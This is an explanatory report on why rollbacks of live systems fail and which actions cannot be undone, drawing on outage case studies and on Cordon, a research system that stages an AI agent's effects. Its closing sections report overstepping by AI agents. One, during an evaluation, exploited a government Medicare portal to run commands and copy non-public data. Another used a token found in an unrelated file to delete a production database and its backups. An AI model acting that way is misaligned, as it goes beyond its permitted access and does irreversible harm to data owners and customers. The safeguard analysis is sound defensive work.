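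The studies also leave out the rollbacks that worked best, because when a system reverts a failing canary within minutes, the failure seldom becomes a serious incident with a written report. The Teams study excluded about 35% of incidents because they lacked a complete report. The figures therefore show how useful rollback is once a problem has become serious, and they probably understate how much harm automatic rollback prevents.

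## Why rollbacks fail on live systems

A prompt rollback can still fail. Some large outages lasted hours or days after operators had found or withdrawn the bad change, and in one case the rollback itself added to the damage.

### When the old version has become dangerous

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because its order router traded out of control for about 45 minutes. The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had just updated it for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that morning. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the American markets regulator, traces the losses to Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers.

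A flag on incoming orders had once switched on Power Peg, and the new code reused it for the new programme. In 2005, Knight had moved the part of Power Peg that counted completed trades, without testing whether the rest still worked. If anything switched Power Peg on again, it would keep sending orders to the exchanges after the customer's order had been filled.

Knight installed the new code over several days from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven good servers. Flagged orders kept arriving, so those servers began running Power Peg too.

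The SEC found that the removal made the problem worse but did not say when it happened, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the rollback. In total, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

The old code had presumably done no harm the day before because no flagged orders were reaching it. Knight restored that code but kept accepting flagged orders. A complete rollback would also have blocked those orders, although this is an inference from the sequence of events and the SEC does not discuss it.

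The SEC says that Knight's technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting puts the system in a safe state even if nobody knows which code is at fault. Knight could probably have automated the disconnection. Unexplained positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could stop the router. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit.

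Installing the code in stages did not reveal the problem, probably because the programme had not started and the new code was idle. The first sign came at about 8:01 on the morning the programme started, when an internal system began sending staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg. Knight had not designed those emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Engineers could check for this danger by running the old version on a server that cannot trade and sending it a copy of the orders it would receive after a rollback. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, the SEC (2013) announced.

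### When the reversal has to travel through what is broken

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent customers a file describing suspicious behaviour to look for. The file made the software read a 21st value when the program had supplied only 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes after sending it.

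Withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty update protected computers that had not yet downloaded it. But more than 8 million Windows systems had entered reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. A computer needs to be running and connected to download a correction, and most of these crashed too soon after starting. A few downloaded it after several restarts. On many others, someone had to start Windows in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file by hand, and if the disk was encrypted, they first had to find its recovery key.

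CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the company's Windows installations were back online by the afternoon of 24 July. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports about 99% on 29 July, ten days after the update was released. Both percentages compare the number of installations connected with the number before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the percentages can't show when the last damaged computer recovered.

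A rollback prepared on each computer would not have needed a download. A small program, like the boot counter in a phone, could count crashes after a new file arrives and restore the previous file after the second crash. It would have to run before the security software reads the new file, or it would crash too. Sending the file to a small group of computers first would probably have helped even more, since the crash came almost immediately. Both claims are inferences, though CrowdStrike did introduce staged releases for these files afterwards.

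When Rogers' core routers failed on 8 July 2022, engineers also lost the network they used to manage them, because it depended on the same routers. According to the CRTC assessment, an engineer removed the policy filter from the first router at 4:43. The central gateways began failing within two minutes, and by 4:58 the core routers could no longer process traffic. The operations centre had no backup connection from another company. Staff took more than two hours to reach the centre and nearly five hours to send other companies' SIM cards to remote sites.

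The incident team suspected two of the changes Rogers had made that night and had to decide which to reverse. Technicians first concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, and neglected the distribution routers that were flooding them.

Neither set of routers had automatic rollback configured. The CRTC's assessment leaves open whether it would have helped on the distribution routers, where the mistake was, but the timing suggests that it could have. A confirmed commit with NETCONF's default ten-minute timer would have expired at 4:53, and an engineer who lost contact at about 4:45 could not have confirmed the change. This assumes that the engineer had not already confirmed it and that the crashed core routers would have recovered without a site visit.

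The assessment recommends a separate management network, backup connections from another company, automatic rollback and fewer changes per maintenance period. Rogers has since built the separate network and improved its automatic rollbacks.

Rogers's risk ratings are also relevant to any plan to give an autonomous system more freedom as it proves itself. Rogers initially rated the seven-phase upgrade as high risk. The change was part of the sixth phase, which the company's rating algorithm lowered to low risk after taking earlier successes into account, so staff did not have to test it in a laboratory. But the earlier phases involved different tasks, so their success was weak evidence about the danger of removing this filter.

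### When the saved configuration is bad or gone

Azure Front Door is a Microsoft service that receives web traffic for its customers at more than 210 sites worldwide. Each configuration change passes through several stages, with a health check at each. When a rollout finishes, the system saves the result as the last known good configuration, which automated rollback uses.

On 29 October 2025, Azure Front Door saved a bad configuration as a good one. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, explain that a sequence of customer changes had produced data that the servers at its sites could not handle safely. The servers loaded the data without trouble, so every health check passed. They crashed later, during a background task that cleared out old data. By then the faulty configuration had spread worldwide and replaced the last known good copy.

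InfoQ (2025) gives the times of the response. The times of the first and last customer failures also appear in Microsoft's review, which Pingoru's *Rise Up incident* (2025) reproduces.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:41 | Customers' connections begin to fail |
| 17:30 | Microsoft blocks further configuration changes |
| 17:40 | Microsoft begins deploying a last known good configuration |
| 18:45 | Engineers begin recovering servers by hand |
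| 00:05 the next day | Microsoft ends the customer impact |

The configuration Microsoft deployed at 17:40 cannot have been the unmodified automatic copy, because that copy contained the fault. Engineers presumably corrected it or found an older copy.

*Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how, during the October outage, a good configuration was available but the servers could not load it quickly. Each server translates the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers into a form it can read quickly, and stores the translations on its own disk. Restarting with those files takes about an hour. During the outage, a defect in the recovery process discarded them, so the servers had to fetch and translate everything again, and recovery took about 4.5 hours.

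Microsoft has changed several parts of this process:

- The servers now finish all the processing before they report success, so a fault of this kind shows up within about ten seconds.
- A separate process on each server, called the Food Taster, loads every new configuration first and handles no customer traffic. If it crashes, the other processes never receive the configuration.
- Engineers can return to any earlier saved configuration, not only the latest one.
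- If one customer's saved settings are faulty, the server discards those alone and keeps everyone else's.

In a drill in January 2026, engineers fed in a faulty configuration. The Food Taster crashed, the system stopped the update within about five seconds, and customers noticed nothing. However, the extra caution slows customers' changes, which used to reach all the sites in 5 to 10 minutes. Just after the outage they took about 45 minutes, and by March 2026 they took about 20.

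Keeping a single last known good configuration is safe only if every fault appears before the next save. If faults can appear later, the system needs more copies. Suppose it saves a configuration every P minutes and a fault can take up to F minutes to appear. When someone notices the fault, the last F ÷ P copies may contain it, so the system needs to keep at least one more than that. If it saves every 5 minutes and a fault can take an hour to appear, it should keep at least 13 copies.

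Restoring an older copy also erases the work done since it was made. For its own critical services, Microsoft runs a separate set of Front Door servers on a configuration that is a day old. This protects those servers from faults introduced in the past day, but they also lack that day's legitimate changes.

Nine days earlier, Amazon's cloud service had lost a working configuration through automated tidying. DynamoDB is a database service that many of Amazon's other services depend on, and programs find it through DNS. According to Amazon's published summary of the outage, one program regularly writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic. Several copies of a second program, called enactors, put the plans into effect independently, so that one can fail without stopping the others. On 20 October 2025, two enactors collided in the Northern Virginia region:

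1. One enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, then ran into long delays.
2. Another enactor put a much newer plan into effect and started a clean-up of old plans.
3. The delayed enactor, relying on its outdated check, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The clean-up deleted the old plan because of its age, although that plan was now in use.

DynamoDB's regional address then led to no machines. Deleting the active plan had also left the records inconsistent, which prevented every enactor from applying another plan. The automation could not fix this, so engineers had to restore the addresses by hand. Connections to DynamoDB failed from 06:48 to 09:40 UTC, and other services took much longer to recover. Amazon switched off this automation worldwide until it could fix the fault.

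The likely remedy is to make the clean-up process check what is in use at the moment of deletion, and to keep one working plan that no clean-up process can delete. The same protection would be needed against an AI agent that deletes backups. Clean-up also caused problems at Front Door on 9 October, when engineers manually removing stuck customer data bypassed the protection system that had correctly blocked it. The resulting crashes affected availability mainly in Europe and Africa. Because clean-up can remove the means of rolling back, it needs the same checks as any other change.

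### When the old and new versions cannot read each other's data

Restoring the old version of a program does not help if that version can't read the data the new one has written. Suppose a hospital's new booking software starts to record video appointments, and a fault forces the hospital to reinstall the old version a day later. The old version might crash when it first opens a video appointment. Or it might open the record, drop the part it doesn't recognise and save the rest, so that the patient travels to the hospital unnecessarily.

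Yongle Zhang and colleagues studied such clashes in *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, presented at the SOSP operating systems conference in 2021. They traced the causes of 123 user-reported upgrade failures in eight widely used systems, including the database Cassandra and the messaging system Kafka. About two thirds occurred because two versions were built on incompatible assumptions about the format or meaning of data.

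Large systems seldom change version all at once, so old and new programs often run side by side and exchange messages. One version may misread a message sent or a file saved by the other. Zhang and colleagues found that three machines were enough to reproduce any of the failures they studied, and that most did not depend on unlucky timing, so a small test could have caught many of them. Their testing tool found 20 previously unknown failures in four systems, and a program that compares data formats between versions found more than 800 incompatibilities.

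The collection contains only reported failures, so it can't show how often upgrades fail. Applying it to rollbacks is also an inference, because it only covers upgrades. But a rollback mixes the same two versions, and the old one is probably worse prepared, because its developers could not have known the new format, while the new version's developers knew the old one.

The mismatch can also arise between parts of one service, as it did in the Front Door outage of 29 October. Tiwari and colleagues trace the harmful data to a series of configuration changes that spanned two versions of the control plane. Each version may have worked correctly alone. Microsoft has since extended its tests to cover such combinations and added fuzz testing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual or invalid inputs.

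The main preparation is to release software that can read a new format before releasing software that writes it, as in the hospital's staged database move. If version 2 can read video appointments but only version 3 creates them, the hospital can safely return from version 3 to version 2, but not to version 1, which can't read them. Engineers can test the rollback on three machines by installing the new version, creating some records with it, reinstalling the old version and checking that the records are intact. An upgrade test that stops once the new version has started would not show whether the old version can handle those records.

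### When the reversal overloads the system

Many services answer most requests from a cache of recent answers instead of querying a slower database each time. Restarting a server to install the old version often empties its cache. If caches normally answer a share h of requests, emptying all of them multiplies the load on the database by 1 ÷ (1 − h). When h is 95%, the database gets 20 times its usual load.

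On 29 September 2026, a routine deployment affecting Microsoft's AI services in Sweden cleared an internal service's caches at a busy time of day, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). Within 22 minutes, the service behind it was receiving about 20 times its normal traffic. Traffic also rose because two other defects sent requests past the caches and customers' programs kept retrying failed requests.

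Automated health checks then prolonged the outage. A server passed its check only if it could connect to the database, and under this load many couldn't. The system restarted those servers, which left fewer to do the work, so more servers failed the check. Engineers tried adding servers and computing power without success. At 15:40, more than five hours after customers first had trouble, the engineers changed the health check so it no longer depended on the database connection. The service recovered 18 minutes later.

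That incident began with a deployment, but a mass rollback could set off the same chain of events. A health trigger could worsen the overload if it misclassifies it as a new fault and starts more restarts or another reversal. The trigger should probably stop issuing reversals once one has begun and leave the next decision to a person or a slower check.

Operators usually restore servers in batches to avoid overloading the database. If a fraction f of the servers have empty caches, the load on the database is 1 + f × [1 ÷ (1 − h) − 1] times normal, where h is the normal cache hit rate. With h at 95%, that is 1 + 19f, so a database that can handle twice its normal load can tolerate about 5% of the servers restarting at once. If each batch needs ten minutes to refill its caches, 20 batches take 3 hours and 20 minutes. A plan to restore every server at once may list a recovery time of ten minutes,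 but the restart would overload the database.

The best batch size also depends on how much harm the bad version is doing. If it exposes patients' records, the hospital might do better to shut the service down immediately and restart it slowly than to leave most servers running the bad version for three hours.

Customers' devices can also cause a surge when service returns. When Rogers's network came back, millions of phones were ready to register at the same time. Rogers limited how fast they could register, as it had learned to do from an outage in April 2021. It restored service gradually through the evening and night. The CRTC's assessment credits this approach with a smoother recovery.

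Amazon had a harder time after restoring DynamoDB's addresses. The system that manages its physical servers had to renew agreements with a very large number of them. By Amazon's account, the renewals took so long that many timed out before they finished, which created more work. Engineers restricted incoming requests and restarted some of the managing machines, and the system caught up at 12:28 UTC, about three hours after the addresses returned. Requests to start new virtual machines kept failing or hitting limits for hours afterward.

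Local copies can reduce this load, because a server that holds its own configuration does not have to fetch it. On 30 September 2026, a pause on updates to Azure's network gateways expired, and many updates resumed close together. The restarting gateways all requested their settings from a central service, which a recent change had made slower. After about 30 minutes of failed requests, the affected gateways fell back to the last known good configurations stored on their own disks, which restored their connections.

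The update system had also marked some gateways healthy before they had their settings, then moved on to their backups, so neither the gateways nor their backups worked. A batch rollback needs a stricter health check before it changes the second machine in a pair. Microsoft ended the incident by rolling back the change that had slowed the central service. It tried the rollback in one region first and finished the others within an hour.

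### When the old version has a known security hole

Attackers sometimes restore old software to reintroduce a vulnerability that an update had fixed. This is called a downgrade attack. In August 2024, Alon Leviev of the security company SafeBreach demonstrated one against Windows. He took control of the update process and used it to install old, vulnerable components on a fully updated computer, which still showed as up to date.

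To prevent such attacks, some devices refuse to run old software even if the manufacturer once signed it as genuine. On Android phones that use this protection, each version of the system has a number called a rollback index. The phone keeps the lowest number it will accept in tamper-resistant storage and won't start a version with a lower one. This stops an attacker from running a genuine version below that number, but it also stops the owner from returning to one.

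This protection can prevent the two-slot update described earlier from returning to the old version. If the phone raised its minimum as soon as it installed the new version and that version then failed, the phone would not start the old one either. Android avoids this by raising the minimum only after the new version has started and marked itself as working. Until then, the phone can still return to the old version.

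Choosing when to raise the minimum allowed software version involves a compromise. If a fault in an industrial controller's new software appears only during the monthly maintenance run, the controller would need to keep its old software available for a month. During that month, anyone who can trigger a rollback can also restore the old software's security hole. The operator can reduce this risk by restricting who may start a rollback, but an attacker might still trigger an automatic one by making a health check fail.

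Manufacturers can keep most updates reversible by giving each release a security number, separate from its version number, and raising it only when a release closes a serious hole. Suppose versions 41 and 42 of the controller's software have security number 7, version 43 closes a serious hole, and versions 43 and 44 have security number 8. A controller that now accepts only security number 8 or higher can still go from version 44 back to 43, but not to 42.

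For the update that fixes the security hole, the manufacturer can prepare a different fallback by adding only that fix to version 42 and signing the result with number 8. If the other changes in version 43 cause trouble, the operator installs this patched version of 42. This is technically a small update rather than a rollback, because nobody has run that exact version before, so the manufacturer must test it before releasing version 43. An operator can't make one during an outage without the manufacturer's signing key.

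The manufacturer can also sign a permit that lets a specific device install a specific old version before a set date. This works for a rare fault in a factory, where an engineer can wait for the permit and disconnect the controller from outside networks in the meantime. It is of little use to a system that must recover by itself within minutes.

Servers usually have no such locks, so a rollback can succeed and restore a security problem without anyone noticing. An old configuration can bring back a departed employee's account, a stolen password or a firewall rule that engineers removed after an attack. A version that looked safe in March may have a published weakness by October. Before an autonomous system makes a change, it should check the saved version against current lists of known weaknesses and revoked passwords. If it finds a problem, it needs another fallback, such as the old version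 with outside access blocked.

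## Actions that cannot be undone

A rollback restores only what the system controls. Suppose an autonomous system runs a hospital's computers and makes five mistakes in one night. By morning, the hospital has restored the computers to their earlier state, but some effects of each mistake remain.

| Cause of irreversibility | Mistake | What the hospital can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Information disclosed | The system publishes a list of patients and their diagnoses | Take the list down and warn the patients |
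| Data destroyed without a copy | It deletes the only copies of last week's X-rays | Repeat the X-rays, which will show the patients as they are now |
| Money or messages accepted by outsiders | It tells 300 patients that their operations are cancelled | Write again, and rebook anyone who has made other plans |
| Physical change | It switches off a refrigerator full of vaccines | Throw the vaccines away and buy more |
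| Harm during an outage | It disconnects the emergency phone line for ten minutes | Try to trace the callers who got no answer |

Each cause of irreversibility needs its own safeguard. A copy would have saved the X-rays but not the patients' privacy. The hospital could have held the cancellation letters for an hour while someone looked at them. It can't do the same for the phone line, where the harm comes from the missing service, so it can only reduce that harm by making the outage smaller or shorter.

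### Disclosure: the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent obtained non-public files from a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was researching medical spending as part of OpenAI's evaluation of an unreleased model. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent turned to the Medicare portal after failing to get non-public data from another government body.

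OpenAI's security team later told the agency that runs the portal, in an email, that the agent had found a way to run instructions on the server through its public reporting page without a password. The agent read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) adds that the agent copied non-public statistics, which were aggregated and contained no personal information.

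Whether this was a hack is disputed. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that the site's archived code directed its statistics service to an address that needed no login. At that point, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs. According to OpenAI's email, the agent also wrote a file to the server, which goes beyond following a link. But the dispute is about blame, and the files are equally hard to take back whether or not this was a hack.

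The agency can delete the test file and close the security hole. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the responsible minister has also asked for the data to be moved to a newer government platform. These steps stop future requests but do not remove the copies OpenAI already has. OpenAI could delete them, but the government would have to rely on the company's assurance that none remained in a log or backup.

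A disclosure matters less if the information can be made useless afterwards. The hospital can replace a leaked password, but it can't give a patient a different medical history. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen passwords or patients' records, and ministers called the impact minor. On that evidence, the disclosure was not very harmful, though it could not be undone.

A health trigger would not have fired, because the portal kept working. OpenAI found the incident on 11 August while reviewing past training activity, almost two months after it happened. On 10 September it emailed a government inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it in the meantime.

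Preparing for a disclosure therefore mostly means limiting what the system can reach and deciding beforehand whom to warn. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary hearing that it is better to inform people early, even with partial information. He also said that OpenAI now monitors its models live during tests. According to Infobae, this allowed OpenAI to report another improper access, to a database in New South Wales, within 48 hours.

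### Physical change: the Marshall oil spill

Commands to machines often come in opposite pairs, such as "start" and "stop", which can make their effects look more reversible than they are. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates pipeline accidents, described a costly example in *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

An oil pipeline near Marshall, Michigan, burst on 25 July 2010 during a planned shutdown. The controllers thought the alarms came from column separation, a gap in the oil that can form when the pressure drops. The next morning they restarted the pumps twice, for about an hour and a half in total, and stopped them each time.

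Stopping the pumps reversed the command, and a program that compared the pump settings before and after would have reported a complete rollback. By then, the two restarts had pushed out about 81% of the roughly 840,000 gallons of oil that escaped. The oil reached a creek and the Kalamazoo River, and the clean-up cost more than $767 million.

### The output-commit problem

Researchers in fault-tolerant computing have studied a related problem since at least the 1980s. A system that recovers from a crash by returning to a checkpoint, or saved state, can undo its own calculations but not what it has already sent to the outside world. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) calls this the output-commit problem. The solution is to make sure, before releasing an output, that the system can recover the state that produced it, whatever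 fails later.

Suppose a hospital pharmacy's program saves a checkpoint at 12:00. At 12:03 it receives a doctor's order, at 12:04 it sends a machine the command to dispense the tablets, and at 12:05 it crashes. When it restarts from the checkpoint, it has no record of the order or the tablets. If the doctor's computer sends the order again, the patient gets a second dose.

The program can prevent this by saving a new checkpoint before it dispenses anything. Or it can log the order on arrival and replay the log after a crash to return to its state at 12:04. The log has to include everything that could change the result, such as the sequence of messages and any clock readings. For an AI agent, the log would also need the language model's replies, because the model might generate different ones the second time.

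The rule causes more delay when several programs work together. If the pharmacy's program relied on a message from the stock program, the stock program may crash before saving its own state and restart with no record of that message. The pharmacy's program must hold its output until the stock program has saved its state too. Designers can make every program log each message before acting on it, which slows all work but lets outputs leave quickly. Or the programs can save their logs in the background, which keeps ordinary work fast but delays each output until every program it depended on has saved its logs.

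This rule protects against crashes but not against bad decisions. If the order named the wrong patient, the program will recover to a state in which it has already given that patient the tablets. An autonomous system that may be wrong should follow a stricter rule and hold an output until the checks that could lead to a rollback have finished.

### Ways to hold an effect back

The most direct method is to hold messages, payments and commands in a staging area instead of sending them immediately. If a check fails, the system discards them before anyone outside sees them. This works for a letter, but it is harder when the next step needs a reply. An agent that books a flight and then a hotel near the airport can't book the hotel until the airline confirms the flight, so it would have to send the flight booking before it had checked the whole plan.

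The equivalent for deletions is a retention period, like the month for which the hospital could block its old database before deleting it. The period has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice the loss. If an agent deletes a table on 1 February and the first program to need it is the quarterly report on 31 March, a 30-day period will have ended four weeks earlier. The agent must also have no permission to shorten the period or empty the store of deleted data, or a single mistake could remove both the data and the protection.

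Delaying an action gives people time to cancel it. Gmail's "undo send", for instance, holds each message for up to 30 seconds. The delay helps only if something could reveal the mistake during it. Thirty seconds is enough for a person who has just noticed the wrong address, but it does not help an autonomous system that does not check the message again.

Some actions can be tried on a small scale first. A hospital with 40,000 letters to send might send 60, wait for replies, and then send the rest. If a fault affects a share p of the letters, the chance that at least one letter in a trial of n contains it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 60 letters, a fault in one letter out of 20 will appear about 95% of the time, but a fault in one out of 1,000 will appear only about 6% of the time. Someone also has to recognise the fault. In physical systems, a small trial may stay below the threshold at which a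 fault appears, as when a weak pipe holds at a tenth of its normal pressure but bursts at full pressure.

When none of these methods is enough, the system can require separate approval immediately before the irreversible action. The approver should see the exact effect, such as the final text of a letter and the number of recipients, rather than the agent's description of it. The approval should also expire. If an engineer agrees at 14:00 to delete an unused database and a colleague starts using it at 15:00, the earlier approval should not allow the agent to delete it at 16:00.

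### Cordon: staging an agent's effects

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built *Cordon*, a system that combines several of these methods. It sits between an AI agent and its tools and treats a whole task as one transaction. When the agent changes a file, Cordon makes the change in a separate copy, which the agent can read as if it were the real one. When the agent tries to send something out, Cordon puts it in an "effect outbox". It also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each later one.

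Suppose an agent is diagnosing an outage. It reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a message to the engineers' chat channel. Each step looks reasonable, so a check that considers each step alone may allow all of them. Because Cordon has recorded that the message derives from the logs, it can detect that the secret might leak, even if the summary no longer contains the key.

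Cordon commits the task only if three conditions hold: the task as a whole matches the user's intent, stays within the agent's permissions and follows the system's policy; every external effect is still in the outbox; and the local changes are still recoverable. Otherwise it discards the copy and cancels the effects. The first condition checks for bad decisions, which the output-commit rule does not do.

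Releasing the outbox remains risky. Once a message is sent, Cordon can only record it for audit or compensation. If Cordon crashes while sending, it resends the message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. If a task has two external effects, an outside service may accept one and refuse the other.

To test rollback, Chen and colleagues ran five scripted failures in 15 trials and compared Cordon with three ways of undoing changes in Git.

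| Method | Median rollback time | Median time including the failed step and a check | Median differences left behind | Trials in which work could resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 178.95 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 100.12 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 100.38 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 111.47 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Cordon's rollback takes only 4.17 ms because Cordon has done most of the work beforehand and just has to discard the copy, but the whole sequence took longer with Cordon than with Git. More usefully, Cordon left nothing behind and work could always resume, whereas even the most thorough Git method failed to restore a file's permissions.

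These trials used local files and no AI model, so they don't show how long it takes to reverse a change to a router or a cloud service. They also excluded effects that had already left the outbox. Cordon can't mediate tools whose effects it doesn't observe, and it copies the working files before running a command, which would be slow on a large system.

In a separate test of 45 risky tasks, an unprotected agent carried out the harmful effect every time. Safeguards modelled on existing products stopped 14 before the harm occurred, and Cordon stopped all 45. But Chen and colleagues built the tasks from five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so the perfect score is weak evidence that Cordon would stop harm from risks nobody anticipated. On subsets of two standard benchmarks of harmless tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

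Waiting for approval was the main source of delay. When the reviewer approved everything, tasks took 31.35 seconds on average, 22.7% longer than without Cordon, and there were 45 approvals in 45 tasks. Excluding the waiting time, Cordon was about a quarter faster than the unprotected agent, partly because the agent made fewer calls to the model. The wait therefore works out to about 12 seconds per task. A real engineer who has to wake up, read the evidence and decide would take much longer.

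### The value of keeping an option open

Holding an action back takes time and money, so an operator needs a way to judge when to do it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied this question in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of building on a natural area. They showed that if better information is on its way, being able to use it later has a value of its own, and an irreversible action destroys that value. This is true even for someone who cares only about the average result.

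Suppose a hospital could delete an archive of old scans and save €20,000 a year in storage. In a year, it will learn whether a research project needs the scans. There is a 30% chance that it will, and the scans would then be worth €100,000 to the hospital. Over two years, the choices compare as follows:

| Choice | If the project needs the scans (30%) | If it does not (70%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
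| Delete now | €40,000 | €40,000 | €40,000 |
| Keep for both years | €100,000 | €0 | €30,000 |
| Keep for a year, then decide | €100,000 | €20,000 | €44,000 |

The hospital's best choice is to wait a year and then decide, but if it considers only the first two choices, it will delete the scans. Being able to act on the news adds €14,000 to the value of keeping the scans, which is the difference between the last two averages. Arrow and Fisher call this the quasi-option value. Even with this value included, the hospital should delete the scans now if the chance that the project needs them is below 25%.

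Keeping the scans also carries a risk. If there is a 1% chance that someone will steal the archive during the extra year, at a cost of €500,000, waiting loses an average of €5,000. That is more than its €4,000 advantage, so the hospital should delete the scans after all. The argument for waiting also fails if the hospital can find out what the scans are worth only by starting the project, because it would learn nothing from storing them for another year.

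### When waiting causes the harm

In an emergency, doing nothing can close off more options than acting. Knight Capital lost an average of more than $10 million for every minute its faulty router stayed connected to the market. Disconnecting it would have interrupted some business that could have resumed later.

Suppose a gas detector in a chemical plant sounds an alarm. Shutting down the plant permanently ruins a batch worth €200,000. Checking the alarm takes five minutes, and a real leak does €1 million of damage a minute. If there is a 10% chance that the leak is real, checking first costs an average of 0.1 × 5 × €1 million = €500,000 in extra damage and saves an average of 0.9 × €200,000 = €180,000 by avoiding needless shutdowns. The plant should therefore shut down before checking, even though both the shutdown and the delay are irreversible. With these costs, checking first makes sense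 only if the chance of a real leak is below about 4%.

A gate that blocks every irreversible action until a person approves it would be dangerous in an emergency, when waiting can also cause harm. The gate should compare the harm from doing nothing with the harm from each available action. There is no time to make this comparison during an emergency, so engineers have to make it in advance and authorise specific actions, such as closing a particular valve when two detectors agree. They also have to check that the shutdown leads to a safe state, because cutting the power may be safe for a machine but not for a hospital ward.

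Enbridge's pipeline controllers were supposed to stop the line if they couldn't explain a suspected column separation, or gap in the oil, within ten minutes. But during the second restart near Marshall, the pumps ran for about half an hour. An automatic shutdown would have removed the controllers' discretion, although it would also have stopped the line for harmless gaps.

### Approval fatigue

If too many actions need approval, people stop examining them. Waghmare and Sufi classed more than half of the tools that change something as irreversible, and their gate would have paused about 1.6 times per run even without an attack. At that rate, an agent doing 1,000 tasks a day would make about 1,600 approval requests. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take about 13 hours a day.

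Hospitals have experience with this problem because their prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous doses and combinations of drugs. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of earlier studies, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. Many of those decisions were correct, since the warnings were often irrelevant to the patient. But doctors who have rightly dismissed many warnings are more likely to dismiss an important one.

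An operator can reduce the number of approval requests by setting retention periods for deleted data, so that an agent needs approval to empty the store but not for each deletion. The operator can also exempt trivial permanent effects from approval and set a budget for small payments. The budget needs to limit both each payment and the total, or an agent could make a thousand small mistakes without review.

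Combining the approvals for a task with 40 effects into one request saves time, but the reviewer may miss a bad effect in the list. Showing the irreversible effects first, with the amounts and recipients, makes that less likely.

The operator can test whether the reviews still work by occasionally inserting a request that any careful reviewer would refuse, with its effect disabled. If reviewers approve half of these test requests, they would probably approve many real mistakes too, and the operator should not count their approval as a safeguard.

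## Rollback for AI agents that operate infrastructure

Engineers can write a reverse step for a planned change because they know beforehand what the change will do. An AI agent, however, works out its commands as it goes. If someone asks it to fix a slow website, it might restart a server, raise a memory limit or delete old log files, and engineers can't write the reverse steps until they know which commands it will run.

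An agent may also be wrong about which system it is changing. Many companies keep a staging environment, a copy of their service for testing, alongside the production environment that customers use. The same commands work on both, so a command that is harmless in staging can delete live data if the agent confuses the two.

Credentials add to the danger, because an agent can use any password or access token it finds. If the same token lets it change a database and delete the backups, one bad command can erase the data and leave no way to restore it.

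Companies already use AI agents to operate infrastructure. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, describes XiHe, an agent that helped with more than 3,000 incidents in a year and cut the time to find a root cause by about a quarter. The operator of another system, DualLane, reported 7.1% agent-induced errors after more than a year of use. All such figures come from the operators that built the agents, and nobody has replicated them independently.

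### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies and kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. The founder of PocketOS, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave this account on 25 April 2026, the day after the deletion:

1. A coding agent, Cursor running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in staging when it came across a credential that did not match.
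2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database.
3. To do this it looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, without realising that it also gave permission to delete volumes.
4. The agent sent a deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give it commands. Railway deleted the production volume immediately, without asking for confirmation.

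The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, the rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

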